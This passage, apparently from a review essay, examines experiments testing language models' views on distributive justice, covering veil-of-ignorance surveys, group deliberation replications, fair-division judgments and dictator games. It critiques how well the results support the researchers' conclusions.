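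Oh and Demberg then generated 50,000 balanced scenarios and gave them to four models in 16 versions, with eight wordings for each pair of labels. Some versions swapped the order of the options or changed the punctuation between the instruction and the cases. In another, the question was which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving. The table shows how often, on average, a model's answer to a reworded prompt differed from its answer to the original. A model that guessed at random would change its answer about half the time.

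| Model | Changed, "Case" labels | Changed, "(A)/(B)" labels | Same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.61% |

The last column is a demanding test. If each of 15 rewordings had an independent 20% chance of changing an answer, only about 3.5% of answers would survive all of them. The 12.61% for Llama 3.1 70B is therefore compatible with stable preferences in some cases but not others, and its answers were most consistent on saving more lives and on saving people over pets. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. That goes further than the data, which more directly show that one answer to one wording is poor evidence of a preference. All four models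 are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

Requiring an answer changes how models respond. Llama 2 often replied that it couldn't choose because people would die either way. Oh and Demberg thought this a good response in principle, but had to exclude such replies when calculating preferences. According to *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), models often delayed a choice with disclaimers about having no preferences, but rarely avoided choosing when the prompt clearly required it. Newer models behave similarly. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3, on questions about how to live morally. The models typically hedged when asked which jobs are morally best. When the prompt added that people disagree and told the model to pick an answer anyway, the advice became definite and resembled that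 of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

A model may hedge when asked openly which principle is just but pick one when forced to choose, and neither answer is obviously its real position. Forcing a choice can reveal a leaning hidden by polite hedging, or create one that didn't exist. Asking the question both ways, and in several wordings, helps to tell these cases apart. If a leaning appears in forced answers but disappears when the question is reworded, the forced choice probably created it.

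A single sentence placed before the questions can also change a model's answers. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) put 42 forced questions about human nature, morality and society to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Telling a model "You are a philosopher" changed few of its positions, "You are a tax accountant" changed more, and adding that the accountant helps clients evade taxes changed the most. None of the questions was about the four principles, but casting a model as a finance minister, for example, may change its answers about justice too.

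A usable survey of stated principles would describe each one in plain words, without attaching Rawls's name to any of them. It would also need to rotate through the 24 possible orders of the four principles, vary the labels, and include a version that lets the model decline to choose. Weidinger and colleagues' study, which used bare labels, suggests that descriptions matter for people too.

### Where a stated principle might come from

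Even if a model endorsed maximin in every one of those versions, its answers might not show why. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests four reasons a model might sound impartial. It might reason without regard to anyone's identity, as Rawls wanted. It might produce a compromise among the positions in its training text, or repeat the norms of educated professionals, who write a large share of that text. Or its developers might have rewarded answers that mention fairness and inclusion. All four could produce much the same paragraph about the least advantaged.

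Neuman proposes comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the finished versions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 70B, using a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The base model scored within the human range on three of the four scales, and the finished version scored significantly lower on those three. Post-training can evidently change answers that nobody was trying to change. A similar comparison on the four principles would show whether support for maximin comes from the training text or from post-training.

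Developers could also teach a model a distributive principle directly by including it in the list used for constitutional training, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers against explicit principles. A general call for fairness would not be enough. For example, an instruction to treat people equally regardless of race or sex does not decide between (80, 50, 20) and (50, 35, 30), because either could be applied without considering who gets which share. To decide between them, the list would have to specify how far the lowest share may fall for the sake of a higher average.

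### When an endorsement counts as a commitment

Lopez-Sola and colleagues define belief functionally, which avoids the question of whether models truly believe things. Under their definition, a model believes something insofar as treating it as a believer helps explain and predict its behaviour. By that standard, endorsing maximin is a commitment only if it predicts the model's choices, and studies that compare models' statements with their actions try to find out whether it does.

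A model committed to maximin should choose (50, 35, 30) over (80, 50, 20) and (60, 45, 27). It should make the same choice in a separate conversation that never mentions the principle, regardless of the order of the options. The endorsement should also help predict the choice, which it doesn't if the model picks (50, 35, 30) nine times out of ten whether it has just endorsed maximin or the utilitarian principle.

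Neuman also proposes testing whether a model responds to disadvantage or to familiar names. Researchers could invent groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, give each an income and a state of health, and then substitute real social groups. They could also describe a society in which the historically dominant group is now the poorest. Maximin favours whoever has least now, so a model that still favoured the group that used to be poor would be following some other rule, perhaps one about historical injustice.

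Neuman also wants a Rawlsian model's choices to depend on what the chooser knows behind the veil, including whether every position is equally likely. This makes sense for a model that endorses maximin out of caution. Knowing the odds removes one of Rawls's conditions for the cautious decision rule, so the model should become more willing to choose the higher average. But if a model endorses maximin as a principle of justice, knowing the odds shouldn't change its choices.

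## What models choose behind a veil of ignorance

Very few researchers have put a language model behind a veil of ignorance and recorded what it chose. Only one experiment seems to have asked single models to pick among distributions of income, and its published results fit on a conference poster. In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave three surveys to four models that anyone can download (deepseek-r1, Google's gemma3, Microsoft's phi4 and Alibaba's qwen3). A team member announced in June 2025 that a workshop on information economics and language models had accepted the work, so all four models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

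### Four societies, four models

In Survey 1, each model chose among four societies, each with a high-income and a low-income group. The instructions said the model would be assigned to one of the groups at random. The averages below assume even odds.

| Society | High income | Low income | Average | Gap | Picked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 | Utilitarian principle |
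| B | $60,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 | Floor of $30,000 |
| C | $50,000 | $35,000 | $42,500 | $15,000 | Floor of $35,000 |
| D | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | Maximin; equality principle |

All four models avoided A. Phi4 consistently chose D, while gemma3 and qwen3 favoured B or C.

Dong and colleagues conclude that phi4 tends towards egalitarianism, but choices from this menu cannot establish that. D has both the smallest gap and the highest low income, so the equality principle and maximin both select it. Lowering both of D's incomes to $32,000 would distinguish the two principles, because maximin would then select C, where low earners get $35,000, while the equality principle would still select D. Another way to distinguish them is to hold the low income fixed and vary the high one. Manski points out that maximin ignores how welfare is distributed above the minimum, so it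 ranks C equal to a society with incomes of $60,000 and $35,000, whereas the equality principle ranks C higher.

The poster's description of gemma3 as favouring "utilitarian or risk-tolerant outcomes" is also doubtful. A utilitarian who counts dollars would pick A, which gemma3 avoided. Its choices fit a floor constraint better, since a floor above $10,000 and up to $30,000 leads to B, and one between $30,000 and $35,000 leads to C. Most people who ranked the principles in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments also put the floor constraint first. But gemma3 might not have been following any principle of justice.

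### Caution alone can produce every choice

Suppose that a chooser cares only about her own income. Economists often describe her attitude to risk with a single number, *g*, the coefficient of constant relative risk aversion. An income of *x* gives her utility

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-g}}{1-g} \quad (g \neq 1), \qquad u(x) = \ln x \quad (g = 1).$$

At *g* = 0 she cares only about the average, and a higher *g* makes her more cautious. "Constant" means that her willingness to risk a given percentage of her income does not depend on how rich she is. For *g* above 1, this is the family of utilities Arrow used to derive maximin as a limiting case, with his *a* equal to *g* − 1.

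With even odds of the high income *h* and the low income *l*, a society is worth as much to her as a certain income of

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}h^{1-g} + \tfrac{1}{2}l^{1-g}\right)^{1/(1-g)},$$

or $\sqrt{hl}$ when *g* = 1. The table gives these values in thousands of dollars.

| *g* | A | B | C | D | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 42.5 | 40.0 | A |
| 1 | 31.6 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 40.0 | B |
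| 2 | 18.2 | 40.0 | 41.2 | 40.0 | C |
| 5 | 11.9 | 35.1 | 39.4 | 40.0 | D |

She switches from A to B at a *g* of about 0.5, from B to C at about 1.3, and from C to D at about 3.9. Four choosers with no views about justice could therefore each pick a different society, and the models in Survey 1 may have differed only in how cautiously they answered.

Phi4 could also have reached D by an even simpler rule, without weighing anybody's claims. D pays $40,000 for certain. Compared with D, A offers an even chance of gaining $60,000 or losing $30,000, B of gaining $20,000 or losing $10,000, and C of gaining $10,000 or losing $5,000. The possible gain is always twice the possible loss, so anyone who takes $40,000 as the starting point and minds a loss more than twice as much as she values an equal gain will turn down A, B and C.

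Researchers could check whether caution alone explains phi4's choice of D by offering it the same numbers as a private gamble, such as a choice between a job that pays $40,000 and one with an even chance of paying $50,000 or $35,000. If phi4 always took the safe job, caution would be enough to explain its choice. If it accepted the gamble for itself but still chose D for society, something besides caution would have to be involved. Cooper and colleagues paired questions in this way for people and found that 79% were averse to personal risk and 87% were averse to inequality in society. Each model has to be tested separately because risk attitudes vary. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT and Llama were more cautious than people in a risk game, and DeepSeek and Qwen were less cautious.

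### Adding a chance to move up

Survey 2 combined each society with low, moderate or high social mobility, making twelve options. Dong and colleagues define social mobility as the likelihood of moving from the low-income to the high-income group. Each model answered 100 times. No model chose A, B or D with low mobility. The other choices were as follows.

| Society and mobility | deepseek-r1 | gemma3 | phi4 | qwen3 | Total |
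|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, moderate | 15 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 26 |
| A, high | 18 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 29 |
| B, moderate | 7 | 25 | 0 | 14 | 46 |
| B, high | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| C, low | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C, moderate | 24 | 10 | 0 | 26 | 60 |
| C, high | 6 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| D, moderate | 16 | 2 | 0 | 27 | 45 |
| D, high | 14 | 14 | 100 | 17 | 145 |

Mobility cannot matter in D, because both groups earn $40,000. Yet the models chose D 0 times with low mobility, 45 times with moderate and 145 times with high. Phi4 made 100 of those 145 choices, but the other three models also never chose the low-mobility version in their 90 choices of D. This is odd but not irrational, since someone who faces three options that differ only in their labels may as well take the one with the most attractive label. Still, the word "high" influenced the answers where it had no consequences, so it may have influenced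 them elsewhere too.

The choices of B are harder to defend. High mobility gives B's low earners a better chance of $60,000 and, on the poster's definition, makes nobody worse off. But the models chose B with moderate mobility 46 times and B with high mobility only 7 times. Across A, B and C, 135 of 210 choices were for a version of a society that was also available with higher mobility. Gemma3 usually chose the better version of C but the worse version of B. Qwen3 chose moderate mobility 78 times out of 100, including 27 of the 44 times it chose D. This looks more like a response to the word "moderate" than a view about society.

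The models may have misread the labels rather than chosen incoherently. In ordinary usage, mobility includes falling as well as rising, so a cautious person might not want too much of it. The labels also came without probabilities, so each model had to guess what "moderate" and "high" meant. Experimenters could distinguish the two explanations by stating the chance of moving up and specifying that nobody moves down.

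Mobility should also change what a cautious chooser picks. Suppose that high mobility lifts half of low earners into the high-income group, and that only final income counts. The chance of ending up with the low income then falls from one half to one quarter. The chooser with *g* = 1 switches from B to A, the one with *g* = 2 from C to B, and the one with *g* = 5 from D to C.

Deepseek-r1 only partly fits this prediction. It chose A 33 times in Survey 2 after avoiding it in Survey 1, as a chooser with a low *g* would. But it also chose D 30 times and B only 7 times. Under the same assumptions, anyone undecided between A and D would prefer B to both, so no single value of *g* explains deepseek-r1's answers. The split may just be variation between runs.

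Phi4 still chose D every time. To prefer D to C with high mobility, a self-interested chooser would need a *g* of almost 11, up from about 4 in Survey 1. Caution therefore explains phi4's choices here less convincingly, at least if phi4 understood mobility in this way. Maximin and the equality principle both still select D, because a low earner in C who never moves up gets only $35,000.

### When the model knows where it starts

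Survey 3 told the model which society it lived in and whether it was a high or low earner there, then asked whether it wanted to stay or migrate. Mobility was now fixed at a low level in A, a moderate level in B and a high level in C. D had no mobility because its incomes are equal. The table gives the 782 valid answers.

| Starting position | Income | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Chose D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
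| A, high earner | $100,000 | 8 | 24 | 61 | 7 |
| A, low earner | $10,000 | 4 | 14 | 78 | 4 |
| B, high earner | $60,000 | 4 | 10 | 74 | 5 |
| B, low earner | $30,000 | 1 | 7 | 88 | 4 |
| C, high earner | $50,000 | 3 | 53 | 22 | 12 |
| C, low earner | $35,000 | 6 | 48 | 40 | 6 |
| D, "high" earner | $40,000 | 11 | 13 | 70 | 5 |
| D, "low" earner | $40,000 | 4 | 12 | 84 | 0 |

C received 66% of the choices. Some of these moves make sense. For instance, a low earner in B gets $30,000 and would get at least $35,000 in C.

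The high earner in A has no such reason to leave. She earns $100,000, and nobody in the other societies earns more than $60,000, but the models had her leave in 92 of 100 answers. Caution cannot explain this. Concern for justice is not an obvious explanation either, because her leaving does not help A's low earners, though she might dislike living in such an unequal place. The models may also have largely ignored the starting position and picked the society they liked best, which would explain why the answers for A's high and low earners are broadly similar.

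From every starting position outside C, the models chose C over B by at least five to two. But when they started in C, they chose B 101 times and stayed only 62 times, which a simple preference for C can't explain. Dong and colleagues call this a status quo effect, but that term usually means a preference for keeping what one has, and the models stayed where they were in only 96 of 782 answers. Asking about migration may have suggested that they were expected to move.

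The two positions in D provide another check because they differ only in name. The "high" earner chose A 11 times and C 70 times, and the "low" earner chose A 4 times and C 84 times. Chance could explain much of the difference.

The models chose D in 190 of 400 cases in Survey 2 but in only 43 of 782 in Survey 3. Phi4 had chosen D all 100 times in Survey 2. If the four models contributed about equally to the Survey 3 results, phi4 gave roughly 195 of those answers and must have chosen something other than D in most of them. In Survey 3, phi4 knew its own position, and D no longer carried the label "high mobility". The design does not separate the effects of these two changes. If the label mattered, phi4's apparent egalitarianism in Survey 2 was partly a response to that label.

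Dong and colleagues also calculated where the population would end up if people kept moving in these proportions. About 55% would live in C, 34% in B, 7% in D and 4% in A. C has the largest share, but the population would not be settled. Averaging the answers for high and low earners reproduces these shares and implies that nearly four in five people would move in every round, mostly back and forth between B and C. Dong and colleagues describe the models' preferences as consistent across the surveys. The models do generally avoid A throughout, but their choice between B and C is inconsistent. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons are sometimes incoherent, and they plan to compare the answers with those of people.

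### Groups of models in the original experiment

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rerunning Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with language models. It used groups of five agents, each a language model with a role description and a limited memory, and told them to behave like college students. The agents ranked the four principles, worked through the paid practice problems and then tried to agree on a principle by secret ballot. They spoke in turn for up to ten rounds by default. Their pay was a number added to an imaginary bank balance.

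| Groups | Maximin | Highest average | Floor constraint | Range constraint | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human students (34) | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 models (33) | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models (33) | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Other US models (33) | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |

The Chinese models were DeepSeek-V3.2 Experimental, ChatGLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Omni 30B. The other US models were gpt-oss-120B, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast.

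Deck and colleagues compare the Gemini groups with the students and conclude that both favour the floor constraint but that the models are more uniform. The evidence for greater uniformity is weaker than it looks. The seven human groups that failed to agree must be the Polish groups whose experimenters called for a vote too early. Among the groups that did agree, 23 of 27 human groups and 29 of 30 Gemini groups chose a floor, so four human groups and one Gemini group did not. Agreement among the agents also means less than agreement among the students, because the agents all ran on three closely related models from one company.

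The choice of model made a larger difference. Maximin was chosen by 14 of the 33 groups of Chinese models, none of the Gemini groups, and only one of the 34 groups of students. This is the best evidence so far that maximin is a serious option for some models behind a veil. Attributing the result to Chinese culture or training data would be rash, because each set contains only three models and one of them might account for most of the 14 groups.

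Language also affected the outcome. Of 34 groups in each language, 30 chose the floor constraint in English, 27 in Mandarin and 17 in Spanish. The Spanish figure is low mainly because 15 groups never agreed on a principle. Of the 19 that did, 17 chose the floor constraint. Deck and colleagues found that the Spanish-speaking agents started with more varied rankings and kept more of that variety during the discussion.

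Each agent first ranked the four principles before any discussion, so the experiment provides data on models' rankings that are otherwise scarce. But the rankings are limited evidence of which principles the models endorse. An agent told to behave like a student may give the answer it associates with students, and Deck and colleagues reused the original income distributions, which appear in a well-known book that the models may have seen in training. They also left out the comprehension test that the students took, because they considered it redundant given the prompts. The answers in the Los Angeles surveys suggest that the test was worth keeping. As with the students, a group's choice of an income floor means little unless we know how high the floor was.

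### Changing only what the chooser knows

Neuman's design is the most useful for interpreting these choices, but so far it is only a proposal. In the abstract of his second draft, he announces data on people, base models and finished models, but the draft contains no results.

Neuman would put the same question to a model under several conditions. In one, the model has no assigned identity. In others, it is assigned the role of a rich or poor person, or of an employer or worker. Behind the veil, it is not told which position it will occupy. One veil condition would give it an equal chance of becoming each person, and another would weight its chances by population. A further condition would use his invented social groups.

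The two conditions about the odds need a small correction. If a society has 20 high earners and 80 low earners, a chooser who is equally likely to become any person has a 20% chance of becoming a high earner, so weighting by population changes nothing. For the conditions to differ, one must give the chooser an equal chance of landing in each *group*, whatever its size.

The four societies from Los Angeles show what the design could reveal. The two groups are the same size in every row of this table except the last.

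| What the model knows | Utilitarian principle | Maximin | Self-interest, *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assigned identity | A | D | Nothing at stake |
| It is a high earner | A | D | A |
| It is a low earner | A | D | D |
| It is behind a veil, with no odds given | A | D | Depends on the odds it assumes |
| It has an even chance of either group | A | D | B |
| A fifth of people are high earners, and it could be anyone | D | D | D |

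Given the same societies, a model that follows maximin always picks D, while a model that favors the role in the prompt changes its choice with that role. The equality principle gives the same answers as maximin here, so the experimenter would have to change the options to distinguish the two principles.

In the last row, D is also the utilitarian choice. If a share *q* of the population earns the high income, the average income in thousands of dollars is 10 + 90*q* in A, 30 + 30*q* in B, 35 + 15*q* in C and 40 in D. All four averages equal 40 when *q* is one third. A has the highest average when *q* is larger than that, and D does when it is smaller.

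This affects how to read Survey 1. The poster says that respondents would be randomly assigned to one of two positions, which most naturally means even odds, but it doesn't give the sizes of the two groups. High earners are a minority in most real societies. A model that assumed the same in the survey, and put them at less than a third of the population, could have chosen D simply because it then had the highest average income.

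## How choices change when the model knows its own position

The veil of ignorance makes a difference only if a model chooses differently when it knows its position. Dong and colleagues' migration survey hinted that models may not, since they gave broadly similar answers as a $100,000 earner and as a $10,000 earner. Other experiments give the model its own share of goods to judge or a sum of money to divide with someone else. Most models look self-interested when they judge goods and generous when they divide money.

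### Judging one's own share

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave seven models division problems that 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, had already answered. Four pirates, one of whom is the participant, divide ten items. In one problem, the participant values all the items at $241 and receives a jacket and a rum barrel, which she values at $58 together. She values the other three bundles at $17, $73 and $93. She has to say whether her share is acceptable.

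Researchers on fair division have several criteria for such cases. The table runs roughly from the strictest to the weakest.

| Criterion | What the participant must get | The $58 share |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | At least as much as she thinks any other bundle is worth | Fails, since two bundles are worth more |
| Proportional | At least a quarter of the total, here $60.25 | Fails by $2.25 |
| Envy-free up to one item | Enough that removing one item from any bundle she envies would end the envy | Passes: without its diamond, the $93 bundle is worth $53 |
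| Maximin share | At least what she could guarantee herself by making four piles and taking the worst | Passes: the best she could guarantee is $57 |
| Proportional up to one item | Enough that one more item would bring her to a quarter | Passes: the silver brick would add $48 |

A division meets a criterion only if every pirate's share does, but the table covers only the participant's share. The weaker criteria exist because indivisible items often make the strict ones impossible to meet, for example when four people all want the same diamond. The *maximin share* is a minimum for one person, calculated from her own valuations, whereas maximin ranks whole distributions. Han and colleagues also included small shares just below the maximin share and large ones worth at least half the total. None of the criteria considers need or merit.

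Each participant answered ten questions under one of five treatments.

| Treatment | Other pirates' bundles | Other pirates' valuations | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden | Hidden | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | Shown | Hidden | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | Shown | Hidden | Keep your share or swap? |
| 4 | Shown | Shown | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | Shown | Shown | Keep your share or swap? |

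Han and colleagues counted a decision not to swap as accepting the share. Each model answered about 1,500 questions in the same sequences as the human participants, with its earlier answers included. The next table shows how often each model's answer matched that of the individual person asked the same question, and how often the model accepted each kind of share.

| | Matched the person | Envy-free | Proportional | Envy-free up to one item | Maximin share | Proportional up to one item |
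|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 81% | 66% | 39% | 46% | 48% |
| Phi-4 14B | 67% | 97% | 64% | 22% | 19% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 82% | 58% | 34% | 42% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 94% | 55% | 15% | 7% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 100% | 47% | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 96% | 48% | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 74% | 41% | 20% | 12% | 15% |
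| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 94% | 53% | 12% | 10% | 12% |

DeepSeek-R1 matched people's answers 55% of the time, a poor result given that guessing on a yes-or-no question would match half the time. No model could have matched everybody, because people often disagreed about the same question. Models matched people most often on very small and very large shares, where people mostly agreed with one another. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent of the seven models, did worse than the much smaller Phi-4. Training on the human answers did not fix the mismatch. Phi-4 learned to give the most common human answer whether or not the share was fair, and Gemma's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%.

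### A strict standard or a selfish one

People and models rank the criteria in the same order, but most models distinguish between them much more sharply. Han and colleagues conclude that the models apply a stricter standard of fairness, but simple self-interest would produce nearly the same answers. The experimenters designed the questions about the three weaker criteria so that the participant either had less than a quarter of the total or envied somebody. If she had less than a quarter, at least one other bundle must have been worth more than a quarter to her, so in all of these questions somebody held a bundle she would rather have had. A pirate who wanted the best bundle and had no views about fairness would therefore refuse all of these shares and accept every envy-free one.

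Hiding the other bundles gives a clue about how the newer models decide. With those bundles hidden, GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% overall across the questions on proportional shares, maximin shares and shares proportional up to one item. A model that accepted every share worth at least a quarter and rejected the rest would score the same if the three kinds came up equally often. When GPT-5.6-Terra could see the other bundles, its acceptance rate fell to 19%, while the human rate rose from 80% to 86%. The model seems to check whether a share is worth a quarter when that is all it can calculate, and to check for envy when it can see the other bundles.

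Treatment 5 is a better test of self-interest because the participant can see how a swap would affect the other pirate. The table shows the share of opportunities that people and models took.

| | Swap helps only the participant | Swap leaves neither worse off | Swap helps the other at the participant's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 48% | 17% |
| Phi-4 14B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.6-Terra | 99% | 85% | 0% |
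| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 83% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 79% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 80% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 85% | 0% |

Six of the seven models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left the model itself worse off. People made such swaps 17% of the time, but that may overstate their generosity. The figure fits 7 swaps in 41 opportunities, and people also passed up more than half of the swaps that would have left nobody worse off, so some of them had probably lost track of the numbers.

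DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit the description of models as more self-interested than people. It took most of the swaps that benefited both pirates, but only about a third of those that would have benefited it at the other pirate's expense. It would not make sacrifices for others.

### The question supplies the standard

People found their share acceptable 73% of the time when they could see the other bundles, but chose to keep it only 31% of the time when offered a swap. Phi-4's rate fell by nearly as much, from 63% to 26%. GPT-5.6-Terra's changed little, from 30% to 26%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25% to 46%, partly because it turned down swaps that would have harmed someone. Models' acceptance also fell when the question used "fair" instead of "acceptable", or referred to the whole "allocation" instead of the participant's "share", although the switch to "fair" affected the advanced reasoning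 models less.

Han and colleagues also had gpt-oss-120B label the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4. When the other bundles were hidden, 75% to 100% of the reasoning relied on proportionality. When the models could swap and their share was not envy-free, 65% to 97% of it concerned only their own payoff. When they saw everyone's valuations and had to say whether their share was acceptable, 56% to 95% of it relied on envy-freeness. The reasoning fits the models' choices fairly well, though written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

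Telling the models they were generous or selfish did not consistently raise or lower the number of shares they accepted. Turning the pirates into siblings or refugees also changed little. This suggests the models weren't playing a greedy pirate, because a new character should have changed their answers if they were. They behaved more as if they had worked out which calculation the question called for.

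### Giving half away

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. A player who cares only about money keeps everything, but Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker found that ChatGPT-3.5 tended to give away half, which they interpreted as fairness. To separate fairness from other explanations, Dodivers and Rafai (2025) repeated the experiment in *Uncovering the fairness of AI* but multiplied whatever the model gave, so the recipient could get more or less than the giver gave up.

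Suppose the player has 100 points and gives away $x$, and the recipient gets $mx$. The two end up equal when $100 - x = mx$, so a player who wants equality gives $x = 100/(1+m)$. The multipliers below are only examples.

| Each point given becomes | For equal payoffs | For the highest total | Half regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Give 25 | Give 100 | Give 50 |
| 1 point | Give 50 | Any amount | Give 50 |
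| Half a point | Give 67 | Give 0 | Give 50 |

In the ordinary game, where the recipient gets one point for each point given, a player might give 50 out of a dislike of inequality, out of altruism, or because an even split stands out as a focal point. With a multiplier, a player who wants equality gives less as the multiplier rises, whereas an altruist, who cares about how much the recipient gets, gives more. Dodivers and Rafai conclude that ChatGPT-3.5's even split was a focal point. They found that altruism explained GPT-4o's choices better than a dislike of inequality did. An altruist who values the recipient's points as much as their own is maximising the total, so GPT-4o's generosity might also be a utilitarian calculation. Both models are old now, but any test that offers only one-for-one transfers still can't distinguish between these motives.

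Some newer results are hard to explain as either a preference for equality or a habit of splitting evenly. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, studied the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Some models offered more than half. Models making offers gave up a large share of the possible payoff, and an even larger share when the recipient was human.

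### What the Federal Reserve researchers measured

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models on a version of the dictator game. The model chose what proportion of a pot to offer another player, who could accept or refuse. If the player refused, the model kept the whole pot, so offering nothing always paid best. In some prompts the model advised "Player A", in some it played Player A, and in others it divided the pot with the user. The table gives the average offers that their regression implies for seven of the models when the models did not have to explain themselves.

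| Model | Advising Player A | Playing Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Scout and the two Mistral Small models told a client to keep nearly everything, but gave away around half when they were Player A themselves. A person with money at stake would more often be less generous as a player than as an adviser. These models may try to get the most for the client when they advise, but try to behave well when they play. A wish to please the user could explain some of the generosity in the last column, but the Mistral Small models offered the user less than they offered a stranger called Player B.

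Their explanations suggest that they had also confused this game, in which the model lost nothing if the other player refused, with the ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by saying that offers of 40% to 50% are commonly accepted, and Gemma defended offering nothing by betting that the other player would take something over nothing.

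Cook and colleagues then estimated how much each model dislikes inequality. If $p$ is the proportion offered, the model values the offer at

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha\max(1-2p,\,0) - \beta\max(2p-1,\,0),$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much it minds having more than the other player and $\beta$ how much it minds having less. Below an even split, raising the offer by one point costs the model one point and narrows the gap by two. The model therefore gains by offering more only if $\alpha$ is above ½. Converted from logarithms, the estimates of $\alpha$ are 0.17 for Maverick and between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight other models. Gemma always offered zero, which left nothing to estimate.

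Cook and colleagues compare the models with human figures of about 0.42 for $\alpha$ and 0.49 for $\beta$. Economists usually assign these letters the other way round, so the human figures may belong to the opposite coefficients, but those eight models exceed both. It is much less certain that the estimates measure a dislike of inequality. A model that habitually outputs 0.5 also gets a high $\alpha$, and when transfers are one-for-one, the formula cannot be used to distinguish this habit from a dislike of inequality.

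The apparent dislike of inequality also depended on how the prompt described the game. In one version with the same payoffs, a currency trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount. Both Llama 4 models then offered nothing, and the other models' offers generally fell towards zero. Hardly anyone thinks fairness requires a trader to give a financial institution a discount, so the lower offers are weaker evidence against a real dislike of inequality than they may seem. Still, an estimate from the original wording describes only what a model does when it recognises a question about sharing.

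### Whether an assigned payoff is a stake

Cook and colleagues say that language models don't want anything. A model can't spend the $510 in a prompt and loses nothing by giving it away, so all of its giving in these experiments is hypothetical. *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024) predicts that even people give more generously when the payoffs are hypothetical, because generosity then costs them nothing.

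A model could still behave as though it had a stake if its choices reliably shifted towards whichever position the prompt assigned to it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found something like this for identity when they asked models to pair good and bad words with the names of rival models. Through the programming interface, where it apparently did not know which model it was, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's in 51% of pairings, which is close to chance. That rose to 91% when a single line told it that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.4% when the line said it was Claude. An instruction to be neutral and unbiased did not remove the effect. Telling a model which identity it has can therefore be enough to bias it, although associating a name with pleasant words is very different from protecting an income.

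When models are assigned payoffs, the evidence on whether they favor themselves is mixed, even within a single model. Phi-4 offered about half the pot in the dictator game but took 99% of the swaps that helped only itself. Gemma 3 27B offered nothing, yet took only 67% of those swaps, slightly fewer than people did. If an assigned payoff gave models a stable interest in their own position, the model that kept the whole pot should not have taken fewer of the selfish swaps. The games differ in many ways, but the most likely explanation is that a swap question directs the model's attention to the value of its own bundle, while a division question directs it to sharing.

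A person who chooses impartially behind the veil of ignorance has lost the information she would have used to favour herself. A model may have had no tendency to favour itself, or only one created by the wording of the question. Its choice behind the veil is impartial only in the sense that the prompt gave it no position to favour. It may still be cautious on behalf of the character in the prompt.

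Neuman proposes comparing the choices a model makes when it knows its position with those it makes behind a veil of ignorance. This could show whether the model favours the position it is given. The experimenter would also have to vary whether the model is asked which society is fair or which one it would like to live in.

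## Dividing goods among others as an impartial allocator

Self-interest and caution cannot explain the choices of an impartial allocator. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave this role to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B.

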